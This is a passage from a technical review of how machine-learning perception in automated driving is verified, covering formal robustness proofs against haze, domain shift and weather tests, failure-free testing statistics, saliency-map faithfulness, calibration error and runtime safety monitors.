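According to the draft, the reliability methods are "not sound", so a model can pass and still fail somewhere between the samples. Formal verification can rule out such failures within limits, and is covered by a companion standard, ISO/IEC 24029-2 (ISO, 2023). In DeepCert, a program called Marabou turns the network and the haze formula into mathematical constraints, then searches for any haze level, up to a chosen maximum, at which a wrong class scores at least as high as the right one. If there is none, the network is robust on that image to all haze up to that maximum.

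In an example from Paterson and colleagues, testing on one small photograph from a general image benchmark found the first error at a haze level of 0.365, but Marabou found one at 0.0723. Between those levels, at 0.18, the network was right again. The test missed the earlier error because it used a halving search, which never looks below 0.25 if the network is wrong at 0.5 and right at 0.25. Such gaps may be rare, since both methods gave the same answer for all 30 speed-sign images checked.

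A proof covers only one image and one formula, so it doesn't show how the network will handle another image, or fog that the formula describes badly. Formal tools are also slow and accept only some kinds of network. Paterson and colleagues ran the sign proofs on their two smallest classifiers, which were 82% and 85% accurate, and not on the larger ones that reached 98%. For a full-size detector, most of the evidence will probably have to come from sampling.

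### New roads and new weather

To test generalization, a team needs held-out data, meaning inputs the developers kept out of training. Hawkins's team sets aside 20% of its German images for internal testing, and people outside the development team build a separate verification set. Held-out German images can show that the detector works on new German signs, but not that it works in Britain. Stop signs look much the same in both countries, but British drivers keep left, so the signs are usually in a different position, and the road markings and buildings around them also differ. Researchers call such a difference between the training data and the data in use a domain shift.

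Zhao and colleagues remove every training image from a region before testing a model on signs from that region. The same design would suit this case, but a team applying it to Britain would need more data. The only specifically British set among the 22 they compare has 2,217 images in eight classes.

Held-out data can mislead even within one country. Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026), in *Don't Test Where You Trained*, found that 89.6% of the test scenes in a standard benchmark for models that plan a car's path lay within four metres of a training scene. They re-split the data by area, then trained one version of each model on the original split and another on the new one. They compared the two versions on 7,941 scenes that neither had seen, in places where only the original-split version could have trained on other drives.

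The three models with sensors scored 3.4 to 6.1 points lower, out of 100, when they had not trained at those places. A model without sensors, which cannot recognise a place, lost 1.5 points. For the model with the largest loss, the gap was 6.9 points where an original training drive had passed and 0.7 elsewhere. Its share of scenes with a score of zero rose from 5.4% to 10.6%. The models had evidently memorised places, and some predicted road layouts that no camera could see. A team with many pictures of the same physical sign should therefore divide its data by location, because a random division can put pictures of that sign in both the training and test sets.

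For changes in weather, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five detectors on 12,424 images from clear days. They then tested them on real images of bad weather and darkness, without further training, and measured the fall in mAP for cars, buses, trucks and people:

| Condition | Test images | Fall in mAP, lowest to highest of five detectors |
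|---|---|---|
| Fog | 490 | 0–3% |
| Rain | 1,661 | 19–35% |
| Snow | 496 | 16–24% |
| Night | 487 | 50–63% |

The large fall at night is hard to dismiss, but the fog result is not very reassuring. The clear and foggy images come from different collections, made on different roads, so the foggy scenes may have been easier. Mahin and colleagues also count any improvement as a fall of zero. Some of the samples are small, with 23 buses in fog and 22 trucks at night. Three of the detectors each found five of the 22 trucks, a rate with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 8% to 45%.

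The study also shows a weakness of performance drop as a measure, which is that it can favor a detector with lower scores. The detector Faster R-CNN kept 80% of its clear-weather score, more than any other, and averaged an mAP of 0.45 over the four conditions. YOLO11m kept only 75% but averaged 0.51. Faster R-CNN is more robust by performance drop, but YOLO11m comes closer to meeting a requirement for a fixed score, as in MLR2.

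If a model cannot handle some inputs, the car may still be safe as long as it detects them (out-of-distribution detection) and slows down or hands over control. Hawkins's system has a simple version of this detection, a pre-processing step that can reject images that are too dark or too noisy. But a sharp, well-lit picture of an unfamiliar British junction would pass that check. Out-of-distribution detection needs its own tests, with limits on both the unfamiliar inputs it misses and the familiar ones it wrongly rejects.

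Taylor and colleagues chose one confidence threshold for mixed weather that should have kept missed objects below 20%, but in fog the detector missed 25%. In a second dataset, with a threshold chosen on clear days, the detector missed 28% to 36% of objects at night. Separate thresholds for each condition brought the misses back within the limit but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image at night. They also require the car to detect which condition it is in, and the camera-based weather estimators they tried could not distinguish fog from other conditions.

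### How much a clean record proves

A test without any failures still supports only a limited claim. Suppose a system fails with probability *p* in each trial, independently of the others. The chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance is only 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*

A detector that misses none of 3,000 signs may still miss up to about one in 1,000. To show that a system meets Qualcomm's example target of one undesired event per million kilometres, a team needs to drive about three million kilometres without an event. At an average of 100 km/h, this takes 30,000 hours, or 300 hours for each of 100 cars, which a large manufacturer could manage.

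A car that exactly meets the target has only a 5% chance of completing three million kilometres without an event, and even a car ten times safer than the target would have at least one event in about a quarter of such tests. If one event occurs, the distance needed to pass rises to about 4.7 million kilometres.

This kind of test is impractical for stricter targets. The BMW framework allows one failure in two million encounters with a partly blocked lane. Supporting that rate directly would take six million encounters without a failure, or 300 million hours of driving at one encounter every 50 hours. A single sensor channel has a rough limit of one failure in 2,450 encounters, so about 7,350 encounters without a failure would be enough. A team could stage or collect that many, but it would still have to show that the channels fail independently.

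The calculation also assumes independent trials, which frames from a video are far from being. Suppose a car films 1,000 stop signs in 60 frames each and the detector never fails. Treating the 60,000 frames as separate trials gives an upper bound of 0.005% on the failure rate. But if the detector tends to find a sign in all its frames or in none, there are effectively only 1,000 trials and the bound is 0.3%, sixty times higher. Counting whole encounters is safer. *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving* (2026) appears to do this when it reports that its system missed 0.49% of objects over 221,068 sequences.

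Encounters can also be correlated, because signs on the same drive share the same weather, light and camera condition. Poh and colleagues allow for this by resampling whole drives when they calculate their margins of error. Fog can last for hours and may be rare in the test data, and a million kilometres in dry weather adds almost nothing to a claim about fog. The test distance has to include the conditions in the operational design domain in realistic proportions, or the team has to make a separate claim for each condition.

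Software updates also weaken the evidence, because the kilometres were driven with an earlier version. A retrained model may fix one error and introduce another, so strictly speaking the count starts again at zero. Even converting an unchanged model to run on the car's chip can alter its robustness if the chip calculates with less precision, and the ISO draft recommends checking for this. The draft requires the team to repeat the original verification and validation when it re-evaluates a system.

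Manufacturers can save some of this effort by running the new version on recorded sensor data. This works well for a sign detector, whose output does not change what the camera saw, but less well for a function that steers or brakes, because the other road users in a recording cannot react to what the new version does. Once developers have used a recorded failure to improve the model, that recording is no longer held-out data, so passing a test on it gives little evidence about failures they have not yet seen.

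## What reviews and expert analysis show about explainability and predictability

A test team can't compare explainability with a limit from the safety analysis, because there is no established way to convert the quality of an explanation into a rate of harm. It can make that comparison for missed stop signs, which it can count.

Pavlitska and colleagues face this difficulty in their risk assessment, which examines each weakness of neural networks in camera perception separately. They judge that poor explainability is "not directly hazardous". But it can hide failures, since engineers who can't debug a model may leave faults in it, and it limits what safety validation can establish. It also helps attackers, because a manipulated input that causes a subtle misclassification is harder to discover if nobody can trace the network's decisions. Pavlitska and colleagues rate that threat as a medium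 risk and attacks on robustness as a high risk.

The mechanism is convincing, but the ratings are their own judgement, not based on incident data or an expert panel. They also give poor explainability the worst rating for controllability, reasoning that the driver would not know about the malfunction. That is a rating of the hidden fault, which could be anything from a missed cyclist to a needless stop.

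The paper's table comparing standards leaves the explainability cell blank for ISO/PAS 8800. This seems to be an error, because it contradicts both the paper's text and Annex D.

### Three uses of an explanation

How good an explanation has to be depends on its use. During development, engineers use explanations to find faults. For example, *Saliency-Guided Domain Adaptation for Left-Hand Driving in Autonomous Steering* (2025) uses saliency maps, which highlight the influential parts of an image, to examine a steering model being adapted to driving on the left. If a map highlights a hedge instead of the lane markings, engineers can cover the hedge and see whether the steering changes. Even an unreliable map can be useful here, because engineers can test what it suggests.

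In an assurance argument, a map that highlights the lane markings would serve as evidence that the model steers for the right reason. An error in the map is more serious here because a reassuring map gives nobody a reason to run another test, so a false claim could stay in the argument.

Explanations are also needed by drivers, who must get a short message in time to act, and by accident investigators, who need the actual cause of a crash. *UniDrive* (2026) reports a study in which 25 drivers aged 20 to 32 compared explanations from two AI models and clearly preferred UniDrive's for usefulness, accuracy and trustworthiness. The participants could judge whether an explanation fitted the scene, but not whether it matched how the model had reached its output. The study is therefore evidence about what drivers like and has little bearing on investigations.

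### How saliency maps are made and tested

The heading "Training safety measures" in Annex G of ISO's August 2024 draft covers attention or saliency maps, interpretable latent features, checks on feature selection, and confidence calibration. This suggests that the drafters saw all four mainly as aids to development.

One way to make a saliency map is to hide random parts of the image and measure how the detector's output changes. *Confidence-Controlled XAI Auditing for Pedestrian Detection under Domain Shift* (Florez-Zela, 2026) does this with a method called D-RISE, applying 2,000 random masks to the area around a pedestrian and recording how strongly the detector still finds the pedestrian each time. It then averages the masks, giving more weight to those that left a strong detection, so the map highlights the parts of the image that the detection depends on. Other methods, such as Grad-CAM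 and EigenCAM, build the map from the network's internal activations. Attention maps show the weights that some networks give to different parts of the input.

A map is faithful if it accurately reflects what the model relies on. The deletion test checks this by blanking out pixels, starting with those the map ranks highest, and measuring how quickly the detection weakens. The score is the area under the resulting curve, and a lower score means a more faithful map. Florez-Zela tested 300 correctly detected pedestrians from each of two sets of street video, PIE and JAAD, with the same detector. The D-RISE maps had these average scores:

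| Detector's confidence | PIE | JAAD |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest third | 0.083 | 0.039 |
| Middle third | 0.125 | 0.063 |
| Highest third | 0.200 | 0.161 |

With a pass mark of 0.10, the average map would pass for the least confident detections and fail for the most confident ones. This difference provides little evidence about the maps themselves, because the curve for a weak detection starts low and has a small area under it whatever the map highlights. Florez-Zela found a correlation of 0.76 between the score and the strength of the detection.

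Comparing detections of similar strength removes most of this effect, but in the middle of the range the PIE scores were still 0.03 to 0.05 higher. A team would therefore need to check its maps separately for each place or set of conditions in which the car will drive. The score also depends on the test's settings. For instance, the test replaces pixels with black, which creates images unlike any in the detector's training data. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) warns that the replacement method and the size of the deleted patches can affect the result.

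Another check replaces the network's trained weights with random ones. The map should then change, because the network has lost what it learned in training. According to *Reliable Explainability of Deep Learning Spatial-Spectral Classifiers for Improved Semantic Segmentation* (2025), Grad-CAM passes this check, but Guided Backpropagation fails because its maps do not respond to changes in the network's higher layers. Its maps can therefore look convincing regardless of what those layers have learned.

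Looking at a saliency map is a poor way to judge whether it shows what a model relied on. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) compared two kinds of map for a model that recognises hand signs. The Grad-CAM++ maps fitted tightly around the fingers, while the Grad-CAM maps spread over the whole hand and beyond. When the model was given only the regions that the Grad-CAM++ maps highlighted, its confidence fell by 97% on average, so it had been using much more of the image. Yet most people would probably trust these sharper maps more. A pedestrian detector's map could mislead reviewers in the same way. If the detector relies partly on the zebra crossing, a map that highlights only the person hides the risk that the detector will miss people who cross elsewhere.

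*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that even accepted tests of faithfulness can disagree. One test keeps only the parts of the input that the explanation highlights and checks whether they are enough to produce the model's output, while another removes those parts to check whether the output depends on them.

Suppose a model recognises a stop sign with 90% confidence from either its lettering or its outline. Map A highlights all the lettering, and map B highlights half the lettering and half the outline.

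| | Map A | Map B |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence with only the highlighted parts | 88% | 40% |
| Confidence without the highlighted parts | 85% | 20% |

Map A does better on the first test because the lettering alone is enough, and Map B does better on the second because removing its parts damages both clues. Both tests are valid, so a specification that set a pass mark for "faithfulness" would also have to say which test to use. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the purpose of the explanation should guide this choice. Their example is the notice that a US lender must send when it refuses credit, and carmakers would need to do similar work for accident investigations.

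### Features that people can name

Latent features are the values that a network computes between its input and its output. They usually have no obvious meaning, but developers can train a network so that some of them match concepts people recognise. *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving*, a 2024 review by Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues, gives examples, including a traffic-sign model that identifies colours, shapes and symbols as well as the sign itself. If the model identifies a stop sign but also a blue circle, it has made an error.

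This comes closer to a pass mark because a team can measure how often each concept is correct. It takes extra work, since people have to define the concepts and often label them in the training data. A correct concept also doesn't prove that the final output depends on it, so engineers need to change the concept and check whether the output changes accordingly.

Similarly, checks on feature selection test whether the model uses the inputs that matter for the task. Covering the hedge is a simple example. The result can become a requirement, such as a limit on how much the steering may change when only the background changes.

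### The 2024 review and what came after

Kuznietsov and colleagues searched three databases of publications in September 2023 and selected 84 papers on explainable AI for driving. ISO/PAS 8800 was still a draft, and they described its scope and guidance as unclear. They sorted the methods into five categories:

- **Interpretable design:** people can follow how the model itself works.
- **Surrogate models:** a simpler model imitates the opaque one.
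- **Interpretable monitoring:** an understandable model checks the output of another.
- **Auxiliary explanations:** the system produces extra information, such as a heat map.
- **Interpretable validation:** an understandable method generates difficult test scenarios.

One review found the evaluation of auxiliary explanations "usually cursory". It warns that heat maps can be fragile, and that attention weights can give a plausible account of a decision that doesn't reflect how the model made it. Its tables mark only seven papers as having a user study, although many of the methods were meant to increase people's trust.

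The 2026 tests of faithfulness address part of that criticism. *Output Type Before Quality* (Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues, 2026) examines whether an explanation is even the right kind of evidence for a safety standard. It derives 19 criteria from ISO/PAS 8800 and three other documents, then judges whether six types of explanation could meet each criterion in principle. ISO/PAS 8800 describes a chain of cause and effect, in which a condition such as glare triggers a weakness in the model and the resulting error spreads through the system. SHAP, a popular method that divides a model's output among its inputs, produces a ranked list, which doesn't show that chain however accurate it is.

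Priyadershi and colleagues, who work at the chipmaker NVIDIA, conclude that identifying hazards, managing data and investigating incidents require causal models, which map how one variable affects another. The conclusion depends on a strict reading of "causal" in the standards, and they acknowledge that other readings would favour causal methods less. They also did the scoring themselves.

An experiment with 1,996 driving clips and seven kinds of image disturbance, such as fog and brightness, shows that causal models still need much improvement. The fitted causal model linked only three of the seven disturbances to changes in the planned path, while a simple comparison of clean and disturbed clips found an effect for all seven. Diagnoses of the cause based on later signals were right 30.4% of the time, no better than always guessing the most common cause (30.8%).

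The simple comparison is a controlled experiment, because the experimenters applied the disturbances themselves and left the rest of each clip unchanged. It is arguably the best causal evidence in the paper, although the paper classes it as correlational. An ordinary robustness test can therefore supply part of the chain that ISO/PAS 8800 calls for, at least for conditions that engineers think to test.

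Some newer driving models state their reasons in words. *Lost in Fog* (Priyadershi and Frtunikj, 2026) tested one of them, Alpamayo R1, on 1,996 scenes under eight disturbances. When a disturbance changed the stated reason, the planned path shifted by 21.8 metres on average, against 4.1 metres when the reason stayed the same. The paper's formula combines the shifts at all 64 points of the path, so a typical point moved about 2.7 metres in the first case and 0.5 metres in the second.

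Priyadershi and Frtunikj propose using such changes as a warning signal, but the test compared each disturbed image with a clean version of the same scene, which a car in real fog does not have. The signal also misses many failures. In the later NVIDIA experiment, the explanation changed in only 48% of the cases with a large shift in the path.

### Three meanings of predictability

Predictability can mean that the same input always gives the same output, which is easy to test. Alpamayo R1's text output is partly random, but Priyadershi and Frtunikj made it repeatable by fixing the seed of the random-number generator.

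Predictability can also mean that people can foresee what the system will do, which is much harder to achieve. In the same experiment, noise typical of an ordinary camera sensor changed the stated reason in 18% of scenes, although it raised the average path error by only a centimetre. The model was perfectly repeatable, but an engineer could hardly have guessed which scenes would be affected. A team could measure foreseeability by asking engineers before each test to predict where the model will fail, then counting how often they are right.

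A third meaning is that the model signals when it is likely to be wrong. This requires calibrated confidence. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the mismatch between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy. Testers group the outputs by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

ECE = Σ (*n*ᵢ / *N*) × |accuracyᵢ − confidenceᵢ|

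Here *n*ᵢ is the number of outputs in group *i* and *N* is the total. Suppose a detector makes 100 detections at 90% confidence and 80 are correct, a gap of 10 percentage points. If it makes another 300 detections at 60% confidence and 180 are correct, that group has no gap, and the ECE for all 400 is 2.5 percentage points.

Expected calibration error (ECE) works better as a pass mark than any score for saliency maps, because it compares confidence with actual errors. But a good average can hide bad calibration on unfamiliar inputs. If a network makes 1,000 detections, all at 90% confidence, and 900 are correct, the ECE is zero. If 50 of those detections were in fog and only 25 of the 50 were correct, confidence in fog exceeded accuracy by 40 percentage points, so the network was overconfident in the conditions where a warning matters most. Ordinary training does not force a network to become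 less confident when the input is unfamiliar.

In Florez-Zela's results, a third of the correctly detected pedestrians in the PIE dataset had a confidence below 0.284, while in JAAD a third were below 0.164. This difference is another sign that a threshold chosen on one dataset may not suit another, although it leaves out false detections and so does not measure calibration. Teams should calculate ECE separately for each important condition. They also need a separate limit on missed objects, because a pedestrian the detector never reports has no confidence score and does not affect the ECE.

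### Explaining the model or monitoring it

Those who want explanations as safety evidence argue that good test results don't show why a model succeeded. For example, a detector that relies on zebra crossings may pass every test that includes one. *What's Really Different with AI?* adds that engineers normally assess conventional components partly by examining their structure, which they cannot do in the same way with a network of up to trillions of parameters. Explanations could restore some of the insight engineers get from that examination.

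*Taming Silent Failures* (Yang and Wang, 2025) takes the opposing view that measured behaviour can be enough when combined with an independent monitor that watches the system on the road. Its framework, FAME, turns safety requirements into precise rules about the AI's visible inputs and outputs, then generates a small program that checks the rules while the car drives. If the AI breaks a rule, the program can trigger a response such as slowing down or making a controlled stop.

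The monitor was tested on a pedestrian detector in a driving simulator. The detector had to report any pedestrian within 30 metres ahead with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames. In 100 difficult runs, with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians, the detector failed 31 times without any sign of trouble. The monitor caught 29 of these failures (93.5%) and used less than 0.1% of the detector's computing time. It raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary runs.

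The results are promising, but the test was small. With 31 failures, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from about 79% to 99%. Yang and Wang calculate that the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 3.6% of runs, which would be intolerable if each alarm caused an emergency stop. They also report how often the monitor detected a failure, but not whether the car could have responded in time.

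In both misses, the detector confidently labelled a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue, so the rule about pedestrians did not apply. Yang and Wang propose a new rule against labelling a true pedestrian as a statue. This rule can be checked in a simulator, where the true identity of each object is known, but on the road the monitor would need another source of information, such as radar or lidar. It would also need that information to catch a pedestrian whom the detector never finds. The monitor did catch a pedestrian who vanished in glare, but only because the detector had already been tracking that person.

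Monitors currently have better support than explanations as a way to control risk while driving, because a team can measure a monitor's missed failures and false alarms but has no agreed way to tell whether a saliency map is good enough. However, a monitor protects only against dangers that someone has written into a rule, and explanations can help engineers find missing rules.

An alarm from a FAME monitor identifies the broken rule and the signals involved, which helps investigators reconstruct a crash. It doesn't show why the detector lost the pedestrian, which they also need to know. Yang and Wang suggest using an alarm to start a deeper analysis of the recorded data, with tools such as SHAP and saliency maps.
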